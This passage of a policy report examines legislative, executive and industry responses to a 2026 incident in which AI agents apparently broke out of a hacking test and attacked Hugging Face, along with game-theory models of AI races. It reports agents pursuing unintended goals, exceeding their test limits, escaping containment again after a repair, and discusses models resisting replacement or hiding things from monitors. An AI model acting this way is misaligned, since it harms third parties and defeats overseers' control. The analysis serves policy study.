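The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. The company would also have to offer such technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to:

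- keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down
- report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

After such an incident, the department could order a company to slow or shut down the system. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. An appeal would not suspend the order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer, so a company that kept its system running for those seven days could owe $140 million.

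A covered incident is one in which the system interferes with an instruction to shut down, conceals something from a monitor, pursues a goal its developer did not intend, or, through unintended conduct, kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they attacked a company they were never meant to attack, so the exclusion seems to apply even though the attack sounds like the pursuit of an unintended goal. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

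Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out another gap. The bill concerns systems that companies offer to others, but OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for the breach.

A lawyer could argue that the bill covers the breach. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which doesn't describe Hugging Face's servers. Another condition is that the company sells this kind of technology, and the bill doesn't clearly require it to sell the particular model involved. But the bill never defines "structured testing", and a company facing fines of $2 million a day would have good reason to interpret the phrase broadly.

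The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and reporting every instance would overwhelm the department. Excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment would avoid that problem and still require what happened in July to be reported.

At the end of November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, its sponsor, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the new Congress in January. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, so he was better placed to push for the bill than he had been in July.

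### The FRONTIER Act and the quarrel over state law

A broader House bill also began before the breach. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in the first week of June. The paper also reports that the White House issued its executive order on AI security that week, and that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation a day after the order. Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they announced on 21 July, the same day as OpenAI's disclosure.

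The draft's most disputed provision would have overridden state AI rules for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake". It would turn the states' rules from a floor, which other governments can build on, into a ceiling. Lawyers and journalists disagreed about which laws it would override. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the draft could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while the Washington Examiner reported that it would leave state safety laws alone. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its treatment of state law would make it do more harm than good.

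The FRONTIER Act kept the provision. The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the provision was aimed at.

Its federal duties increase with the size of the developer:

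- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must report critical safety incidents and publish information about each new model.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an annual audit.
- One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must let a licensed outside organisation assess continually whether its safeguards are adequate.

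The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes much closer to covering the breach than the kill switch bill does. It lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, with no requirement that anyone be hurt and no exception for testing. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI might have disputed whether an agent that reaches the internet without permission counts.

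The reporting deadline matters too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the June draft allowed 15 days and the July bill 72 hours. On 27 June OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the hacking test. If the reporting period had started then, a 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, during the attack, and a 72-hour limit on 30 June, eleven days before the attack began. This assumes that the responders would have recognised the alert as a reportable incident, but at the time they didn't think it serious enough to stop the test.

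The government's power to act on such a report would be narrower. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The breach would probably have led to a report but not a suspension order. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill in general for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events.

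Some of the fines are also small. A developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI. Violating the reporting rules could cost far more, at $1 million a day. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* found that the bill gave whistleblowers no channel of their own, so employees would get little help in reporting violations.

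LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the original bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws stronger than the federal rules. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, so the bill may have lost its leading Republican.

### Congress misses its chance before the election

September was the obvious time for Congress to rush through a law in response to the breach, before members went home to campaign for the November midterm elections. More AI incidents had become public over the summer, and the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for action. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders, citing the "summer’s wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. They asked for binding standards set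 by the government, independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed.

*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes three Senate proposals, none of which had a date for a vote. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a kill switch bill. Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a bipartisan bill covering national security, civil liberties and workers. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed the budget and other work that Congress hadn't finished and doubted it would get to AI.

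The House was no closer to passing AI safeguards. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay the recess until members had passed them. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. By 16 September, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the chance to act before the election as "essentially shut".

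Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained the delay by saying that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". He said this eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, and the breach had not been that moment for the Senate.

### Stronger bills after the election

The proposals became much more ambitious after the election. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed around the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have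 advanced models evaluated, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

MONITOR would make companies obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would not by itself have stopped the breach, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. FRONTIER remains the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

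SAFE is the proposal best suited to the breach. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. Developers would then have to pay for harm that currently falls on others, even if regulators had not noticed anything wrong.

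The bill would also let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. But most of SAFE's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

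*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says Democrats will control both chambers from January. That improves the prospects of all three bills, although only SAFE has a Republican among its formal sponsors. A bill would still need the signature of a president who opposed regulation in September, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

### Promises to the White House

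The White House moved faster than Congress because it mostly asked companies for voluntary commitments. This approach also predated the breach. California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models* describes agreements for the Commerce Department to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. They built on agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024. The June executive order also relied on voluntary testing.

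A voluntary framework followed in August 2026, but the White House did not publish it, so outsiders could not check whether companies were keeping to it. On 29 September President Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (An executive order that day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* explains.)

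The Accord gained deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards are settled.

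An outside auditor might have prevented the breach, but only with access to OpenAI's internal alerts and the authority to stop a test. The companies have accepted deadlines, so it is easy to see who is late, but the Accord's commitments are still voluntary.

Even so, "voluntary" understates the government's influence. Any company that refuses a White House request has to consider the export controls that made Anthropic switch off Mythos and Fable in June. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the administration is already something like a gatekeeper, but it follows no published rules and may act differently under another president.

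### Europe investigates and Britain proposes a compact

The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. On 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. The timing was a coincidence, because legislators had set the date two years earlier. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

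The Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but this duty has gaps. The definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Copying another company's private code may not qualify. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the July tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

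The exemption resembles the one in the American kill switch bill and probably has the same origin. The people who wrote these rules expected the danger to begin when a company released a product and saw testing as the way to prevent it, but in July the test itself caused the harm.

The Commission seems prepared to challenge that reading. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The investigations would test whether an existing law covers this kind of incident. They might take a long time, since the Commission still had not decided its January case about Grok's sexual images.

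Britain's proposal is much broader and less definite. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

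Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). An international agreement could resolve companies' fear of losing to foreign competitors, which no national law can do. But it needs the consent of governments that disagree about AI, and Britain could have passed a law in the meantime.

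### AI companies ask for limits

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The main worry behind such proposals is that AI systems will soon do most AI research themselves, and that progress will become too fast for people to supervise.

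Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 12 September that the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support. Rahm Emanuel, once President Obama's chief of staff, told the Associated Press that no industry had ever asked him for regulation before. OpenAI had already asked for regulation, however. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that powerful AI models should need a licence, and the company released its blueprint for federal rules seven weeks before its disclosure.

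In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give people time to discover how the new model behaves under pressure. OpenAI's agents, for example, had been breaking rules for about six weeks before they reached Hugging Face. Amodei opposes a general pause.

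On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions and usually a more capable model.

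Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which improves a model in ways the measure doesn't capture. That would be unfortunate, because reinforcement learning had rewarded OpenAI's agents for breaking into places they shouldn't.

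None of these proposals is binding yet. The companies say they want a limit that applies to all of them, which fits Russell's account of executives who would like to disarm but can't do it alone, but asking for a limit requires little of them. Better evidence of their intentions will come if a bill such as SAFE nears a vote and they have to support or oppose particular clauses.

### The case against new law

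David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they were supposed to control. A company with thousands of staff can afford evaluators, audits and lawyers more easily than a small rival, so it may welcome rules that keep the rival small.

It is reasonable to suspect that safety rules would protect the leading AI companies from competition, but this is less of a concern with the House bills introduced in July. The kill switch bill would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million from AI, and the FRONTIER Act would impose its heaviest duties only on companies that have spent $10 billion on AI. Start-ups would fall below both thresholds. The concern is stronger for a licence for every advanced model or a limit on how fast models may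 improve, since either could stop a competitor from catching up with today's leaders.

Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has suggested that existing cyber law is probably enough. His view deserves attention because his company was the victim. Breaking into computers is already illegal, and a company that carelessly harms another can already face a lawsuit. But Delangue isn't neutral, because Hugging Face distributes models that other people build, and strict rules on developers could reduce the supply.

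Existing law is poorly suited to a case like this one. The main American computer crime statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI says nobody there intended the attack. A negligence suit doesn't require intent, but it can begin only after somebody has suffered harm and found out who caused it. Neither the statute nor negligence law requires a company to tell the government in June that its agents have started reaching the internet.

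Another argument for waiting is that legislators in a hurry write bad laws. The kill switch bill is weak evidence for this. Its sponsors promoted it by citing a breach that it apparently doesn't cover, but they had drafted it before they knew about that breach, so the bill was mainly outdated rather than rushed. A committee could fix the exclusion with a short amendment, which would show that Congress had learned something specific from what happened in July.

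### What less than five months can show

The table sorts the main measures by when work on them began, whether they bind companies and whether they would have applied to the breach.

| Measure | Under way before 21 July? | Binding? | Would it have covered the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in force since January | Yes | Doubtful, as nobody was injured |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, already signed | From January 2027 | Not yet in force |
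| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, through the legislature in May | From January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Yes, law since 2024 | Yes | Disputed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, in print by 13 July | Only if it passes | Apparently not |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a June draft | Only if it passes | Probably for reporting, but not for a shutdown order |
| MONITOR Act | No | Only if it passes | Not through its release licence |
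| SAFE AI Act | No, first outline in November | Only if it passes | Yes, through liability |
| White House Accord | Partly, as earlier voluntary testing | No | Depends on the auditors' powers |
| Manchester Compact | No | No agreed text yet | Too early to say |

Every binding law in the table began before the breach. This is strong evidence that frightening incidents don't make legislatures act quickly, at least when they kill nobody and most voters never feel their effects. It is much weaker evidence about whether the breach will eventually lead to a law. At the same point after Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission had not yet published its report, and Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill.

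The clearest change since July is that legislators are proposing stricter bills. In June, the leading House draft would have overridden state rules and relied mainly on companies' own frameworks. By December, all three main bills left stronger state laws in place, and one would put government evaluators inside the companies.

The breach was not the only event that could have moved Congress in this direction. Bullock dates a remarkable shift in the debate, especially within the Trump administration, to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. Over the summer, Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacking incidents of their own and whistleblowers came forward, and the Democrats then won an election. No comparable country had the same politics without the breach, so nobody can isolate its effect as Luca and colleagues did for mass shootings.

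Slow progress also does more harm here than it did with nuclear power or oil tankers. Reactors changed little in the months it took the Kemeny Commission to report. In the four months after its disclosure, OpenAI released two new versions of its strongest model and shelved another. A law that takes two years to pass and another 18 months to take effect could govern systems very different from the ones that prompted it.

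## What decides whether a shock brings reform

The Hugging Face breach changed how OpenAI works, but by early December 2026 it had not led to a binding rule for any other developer. Some of the earlier shocks did bring changes that reached nearly everyone. The table lists the answers to the four questions for each case, along with the outcome.

| Case | Who bore the cost of not changing? | Fixed date? | Cheap workaround one party could adopt alone? | Gatekeeper? | Outcome |
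|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | Mostly growing networks and people sharing addresses | No | Yes, address translation | No | About half of users have IPv6, 36 years after the forecast |
| Y2K | Mostly the computers' owners | Yes | Yes, windowing | Auditors, regulators, large customers | Large organisations repaired their systems on time, mostly with the workaround |
| SHA-1 on the web | Mostly visitors to websites | Only once browser makers set one | No | Browser makers | Nearly all sites switched |
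| SHA-1 in Git | Anyone relying on tampered code | No | Yes, a library that detects attacks | No | Patch in place, SHA-1 still the default |
| Three Mile Island | The owner, and other companies through the backlash | No | Blaming the crew | The NRC, later insurers | Reform at every American plant |
| Chatbot failures | Users and people in the images, until they sued | No | Yes, filters and new instructions | Courts and regulators, slowly | Quick patches, then laws on children and sexual images |
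| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face and OpenAI | No | Yes, closing the escape routes | None with clear authority over testing | Changes inside OpenAI only |

Y2K, the best-known example of a deadline forcing change, made organisations worldwide act even though a cheap workaround was available. Most of them used the workaround, which kept two-digit years and had software infer the century from a fixed window of years. It turned out well because little harm remained when the windows expired.

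Neither the nuclear reforms nor the web's move away from SHA-1 had a natural deadline, but in both cases a gatekeeper applied pressure. The NRC withheld licences, and browser makers announced dates for rejecting SHA-1 certificates. No gatekeeper pressed networks to drop IPv4 or Git users to drop SHA-1, and both groups still widely use the old standard.

But a gatekeeper was not enough. The NRC already licensed reactors in 1977, when the valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and it did almost nothing until a core melted. A shock may matter mainly because it persuades a party that already has power over others to use it. This would help explain why the July breach had so little effect outside OpenAI, since no regulator had clear authority over tests inside an AI company.

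In several cases, somebody also shifted the consequences onto the party that could make the change. A forged certificate did a shop little harm until Chrome's warnings began to put off its customers. Chatbot companies faced few consequences for harm to users until families sued.

### A simple rule for when the workaround wins

A small calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows why it matters who pays. Suppose a company can adopt a workaround that costs W or a reform that costs R. The workaround leaves harm Hw and the reform leaves harm Hr. The company bears a share s of whatever harm remains, and other people bear the rest. If it considers only its own costs, it picks the workaround when

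W + s·Hw < R + s·Hr

Suppose W = 5, R = 100, Hw = 400 and Hr = 50, and the company bears a tenth of the harm (s = 0.1).

- The company pays 5 + 40 = 45 for the workaround and 100 + 5 = 105 for the reform, so it picks the workaround.
- Society as a whole pays 5 + 400 = 405 for the workaround and 100 + 50 = 150 for the reform, so it loses by the company's choice.

The reform costs the company 95 more than the workaround and prevents 350 of harm. The company will therefore choose reform only if its share of that 350, s, is more than 95, or above about 0.27 of the total.

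A frightening incident can change the company's decision by raising its estimate of the harm. But if s stays at 0.1, the gap between Hw and Hr has to nearly triple, from 350 to more than 950, before the company changes its mind. The gap would also have to stay that large until the company had finished the reform.

Liability can have the same effect with a much smaller change. If courts made the company pay for a fifth of the harm it causes to others, s would rise from 0.1 to 0.28. The workaround would then cost the company 117 and the reform 114. A gatekeeper could also bring reform by forbidding the workaround or imposing a penalty of more than 60 on it, without changing anyone's opinion of the danger.

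Making reform cheaper also works. In this example, the company would choose reform if R fell below 40. Free replacement certificates helped websites leave SHA-1, and Reliance Jio adopted IPv6 early because it had no old network to convert.

Sometimes the workaround is also the better choice for society. If it left harm of only 120, the total cost to society would be 125 with the workaround and 150 with the reform. Address sharing may well be such a case. Real companies don't know these numbers. They may also discount a lawsuit that is years away or that they expect to win, which further reduces the share of the harm they take into account.

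### When a shared disaster cancels out

The cost rule assumes that a company's choice affects how much harm occurs. In a race, however, a developer may believe that its rival will cause the disaster anyway. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models such a race, in which the harm from a shared disaster affects neither side's decision.

Tan's full version also counts the cost of deploying the AI, I, and gives the leader the prize V only if there is no disaster. If a disaster has probability p and costs each developer D, and the runner-up gets nothing, then:

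- leading is worth (1 − p)V − pD − I
- following is worth −pD

A developer therefore prefers to lead whenever (1 − p)V is greater than I.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V = 50, I = 10, p = 0.2 and D = 200. Leading is worth 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, and following is worth −40. Both developers would be better off if neither deployed, but each expects the other to go ahead and would rather lose 10 than 40. If a warning shot then convinces them that a disaster would be twice as bad, D rises to 400, leading is worth −50 and following is worth −80. Both values fall by 40, so leading is still better by 30.

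In this example, developers deploy at an expected loss when the prize is between 12.5 and 62.5, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". When D doubles, the upper end rises to 112.5, because deploying now carries an expected loss at more values of the prize and developers still deploy.

In the cost rule, Hw and Hr are equal here, because the harm is the same whether one developer holds back or rushes. Even a developer that bore all of the harm would therefore have no reason to hold back. A cost that only the leader bears does change the decision. If the leader alone owed an extra 150 after a disaster, its advantage of 30 would disappear, since 0.2 × 150 = 30.

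A court might not survive a global catastrophe to collect the money, so Tan proposes that developers deposit it beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Closing the suicide region completely would require a deposit of twice D, which Tan admits nobody could afford if D is the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still narrow the region.

In the model, alarm can slow a race without any new law if it changes how likely developers think they are to lose control of their systems. That probability (p) affects whether a developer prefers to lead or follow, while the harm from losing control (D) cancels out. If an incident convinced both developers that their systems would fail 85% of the time, leading would be worth 2.5 less than following, and neither would want to go first. So evidence that developers can't control their systems should slow a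 race more than evidence that losing control would be terrible.

### Can one developer make the race safer by slowing down?

Tan's result depends on three assumptions: the winner takes nearly everything, a disaster hurts both sides equally, and a developer can't make the disaster less likely by waiting. Economists and philosophers who drop the last assumption get quite different answers.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins after pausing has none. Pausing therefore reduces the danger, and the cost of catastrophe no longer cancels. For evenly matched states that are fairly sure what building the technology requires, their formulas give these results when the winner takes everything:

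- If a catastrophe would cost less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. In this model, a warning shot that makes a catastrophe look much worse can stop the race. But each state chooses only once, so the model doesn't cover what happens if one secretly restarts.

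*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed, pause or restart at any time while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. Pausing lets safety research catch up, and the leader can restart if its rival does not reciprocate.

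With one set of values from their paper, racing is the only stable outcome if the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5. An outcome is stable if neither firm could gain by changing its own plan. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are stable, and above 1, perpetual racing is no longer stable. More fear therefore favours restraint, the opposite of Tan's conclusion. But if safety has already fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing even when restraint would otherwise be stable.

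Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can hide a new model until release can build up a lead before its rival responds. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that when firms can't quickly see whether a rival has stopped, or strongly suspect that it never will, both may race until disaster strikes.

A fourth model suggests that restraint by one company helps only a little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs during the period in which AI goes from automating the programming behind AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Slower progress reduces the risk by giving safety research more time. But each lab counts only a third of the risk its speed adds for the industry, while keeping all the benefit of arriving early.

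Gan starts with all three labs spending half their computing on research, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab cuts its research almost to zero, its rivals still spend 35% of their computing on research, and the chance falls only to 57%. If a common rule made all three cut back as far as the first lab, the chance would fall to 6%. One lab acting alone therefore reduces the chance by about a quarter as much as the rule would.

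More safety work without a limit on speed has a similar weakness. If every lab raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%, partly because the labs would then race faster. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

These percentages are illustrative. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to spend half their computing on research. Lowering the 75% to 25% makes the gap between racing and a common rule much smaller but doesn't close it.

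### How the developers behaved in 2026

OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. In August, Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI said securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays". The company was trying to catch up with Anthropic at the time, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* noted that slowing down could hurt it commercially.

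OpenAI's slowdown counts against the idea that no developer will ever slow down alone, but it is a poor test of Tan's model because the breach was not a shared disaster. The breach damaged OpenAI's own systems and reputation and did not affect its rivals in the same way. OpenAI also faced political pressure. TechSpot noted that it announced the slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow. Such harm and pressure fall on particular companies and do not cancel out across companies, so they can change behaviour even in Tan's model.

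The slowdown was also smaller than it looked. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the reinforcement learning computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while that allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. Because the other models already used far more computing, their increase offset about 85% of the fall, and the total hardly changed.

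One week's figures can't show how much progress OpenAI gave up, and work on weaker models may advance the frontier less. Reinforcement learning had also fallen sharply in late July, when OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. Still, a restriction on one model left researchers free to use the same chips on another.

Tan's assumption that second place is worth nothing doesn't describe the 2026 market either. OpenAI was behind Anthropic that summer, yet hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. The assumption concerns a future AI that would let its owner dominate every field, and its effect on the race depends on whether decision-makers expect such an AI. If they do, they may accept enormous risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind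 a rival.

AI executives' public remarks fit a problem of trust better than an unstoppable race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh's July paper starts from these remarks. The remarks are weak evidence, because a promise to pause if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until its competitors pause.

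The three assumptions therefore hold only in part, and the claim that a warning shot can't slow the race is too strong. The events of 2026 are consistent with the narrower claim that alarm slowed one company for a few weeks, when that company also had losses of its own, but did not constrain the others.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Seven cases are too few to show which of the four answers matters most. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations of answers, so seven cases leave at least nine combinations without an example. The cases are also famous, and people tend to remember shocks that led to sweeping change or notorious failure. Hundreds of duller problems may have ended in sensible repairs that nobody wrote about. Hindsight also affects the answers, since a gatekeeper is easier to recognise after it has used its power.

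Comparisons between cases that were alike in most ways deserve more weight than the table as a whole. The web and Git relied on the same broken hash function. Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had similar reactors, the same stuck valve and the same regulator, but the much greater damage at Three Mile Island brought a very different response. Each pair rules out some other explanations, though neither is a controlled experiment.

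A more serious problem with the IPv4 comparison is that AI agents can find ways around a fix. A network that installs a translator can expect it to keep working, but one of OpenAI's agents found a new way out within two days of the July repair. SHA-1 is a closer comparison because attackers kept improving their methods. But SHA-1 itself did not change, whereas AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

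In the cost rule, this means Hw, the harm left by the workaround, grows. Suppose it starts at 400 and doubles every year while everything else stays the same. A company that bears a tenth of this harm will prefer reform once Hw passes 1,000, during the second year. Reform was already better for society at the start, so the company's delay harms other people.

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar distinction about OpenAI's new safeguards. In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, he says they are "probably enough" for the current generation of agents if OpenAI implements them well, but asks how the company will keep pace as capabilities increase. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, so that its defences improve along with the models they guard against. That might work, but it also makes the defences depend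 on models that OpenAI must be able to trust.

AI is easier to change than the older technologies in one respect. A company that runs its models on its own servers can replace them for every customer in a day, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Nobody could replace the world's routers or reactors that quickly. A developer loses this advantage once it publishes a model for others to download.

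Many small patches can also add up to reform, as they did in air travel. Most of the NRC's changes after Three Mile Island were modest too, but they added up because the agency required them at every plant. No agency yet requires patches across all AI companies.

Somebody inside each company also has to notice when several faults have the same cause. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI moved its work on biological and hacking risks into the teams that build the systems. In support of the move, the article argues, fairly, that a central team can collect warnings that nobody acts on. But separate teams can each fix their own part of a problem and miss the rest, as OpenAI's security staff did with the July repair.

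## Strategies that count on a crisis, and their critics

People who want binding rules for AI disagree about how much a crisis could help. Some are drafting laws now so they are ready after the next crisis. Others expect the public to misread the crisis or governments to respond badly, and some think leaders could act without one. The Hugging Face breach is a partial test of each view.

### Have the plans ready

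The economist Milton Friedman described this strategy in his preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around", as quoted in Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023). Friedman saw his job as adding alternatives to what Kingdon calls the policy stream and keeping them available until politicians needed them.

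The strategy works for AI only if there are crises that people survive. Early safety researchers often expected none, because they thought a misaligned AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. Some researchers now think this view is outdated. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expects to be replaced might make a clumsy attempt early. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one could overestimate its chances. OpenAI's agents, for example, exploited a previously unknown software flaw, but most of what they tried against Hugging Face failed.

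These researchers want people to decide beforehand what evidence would change their minds and what they would do next. Some propose a plan for the first 72 hours after an incident, covering who will explain it to journalists, who will brief officials and which law to ask for.

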